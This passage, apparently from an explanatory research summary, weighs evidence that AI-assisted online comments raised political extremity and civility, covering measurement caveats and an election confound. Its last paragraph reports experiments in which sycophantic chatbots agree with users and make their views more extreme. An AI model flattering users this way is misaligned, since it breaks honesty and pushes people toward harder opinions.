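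Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were replying to. This strengthened agreement between allies more than it softened disagreement between opponents. Extremity rose mostly among people who seldom commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that looked human-written.

It is hard to know how much of this ChatGPT caused. The researchers had to guess which comments were AI-assisted, and their cutoff labels 30% of the sample as AI-assisted even though much of the sample predates ChatGPT. They measured political slant by counting phrases that each party uses in Congress, and AI tends to write longer, more formal comments that may contain more of these phrases. The months after ChatGPT's release also followed a midterm election, but Wang and colleagues ran several tests that make the election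 an unlikely explanation for the growing extremity. A comment drafted with AI can also be more extreme or more polite than the person who posts it.

Of the two mechanisms, chatbots' tendency to agree with users has the stronger experimental support. Experiments show that sycophantic chatbots make views more extreme, but none has yet shown ordinary chatbot use bringing a population's political opinions closer together. The effect is most likely to appear in the spread of opinion on a scale. It would not appear in the two-policy variance p(1-p), or in a feeling thermometer if chatbots make people more polite to opponents while hardening their views. But the only measured increase in spread from ordinary conversations is small and uncertain, and it comes from a single conversation per person.
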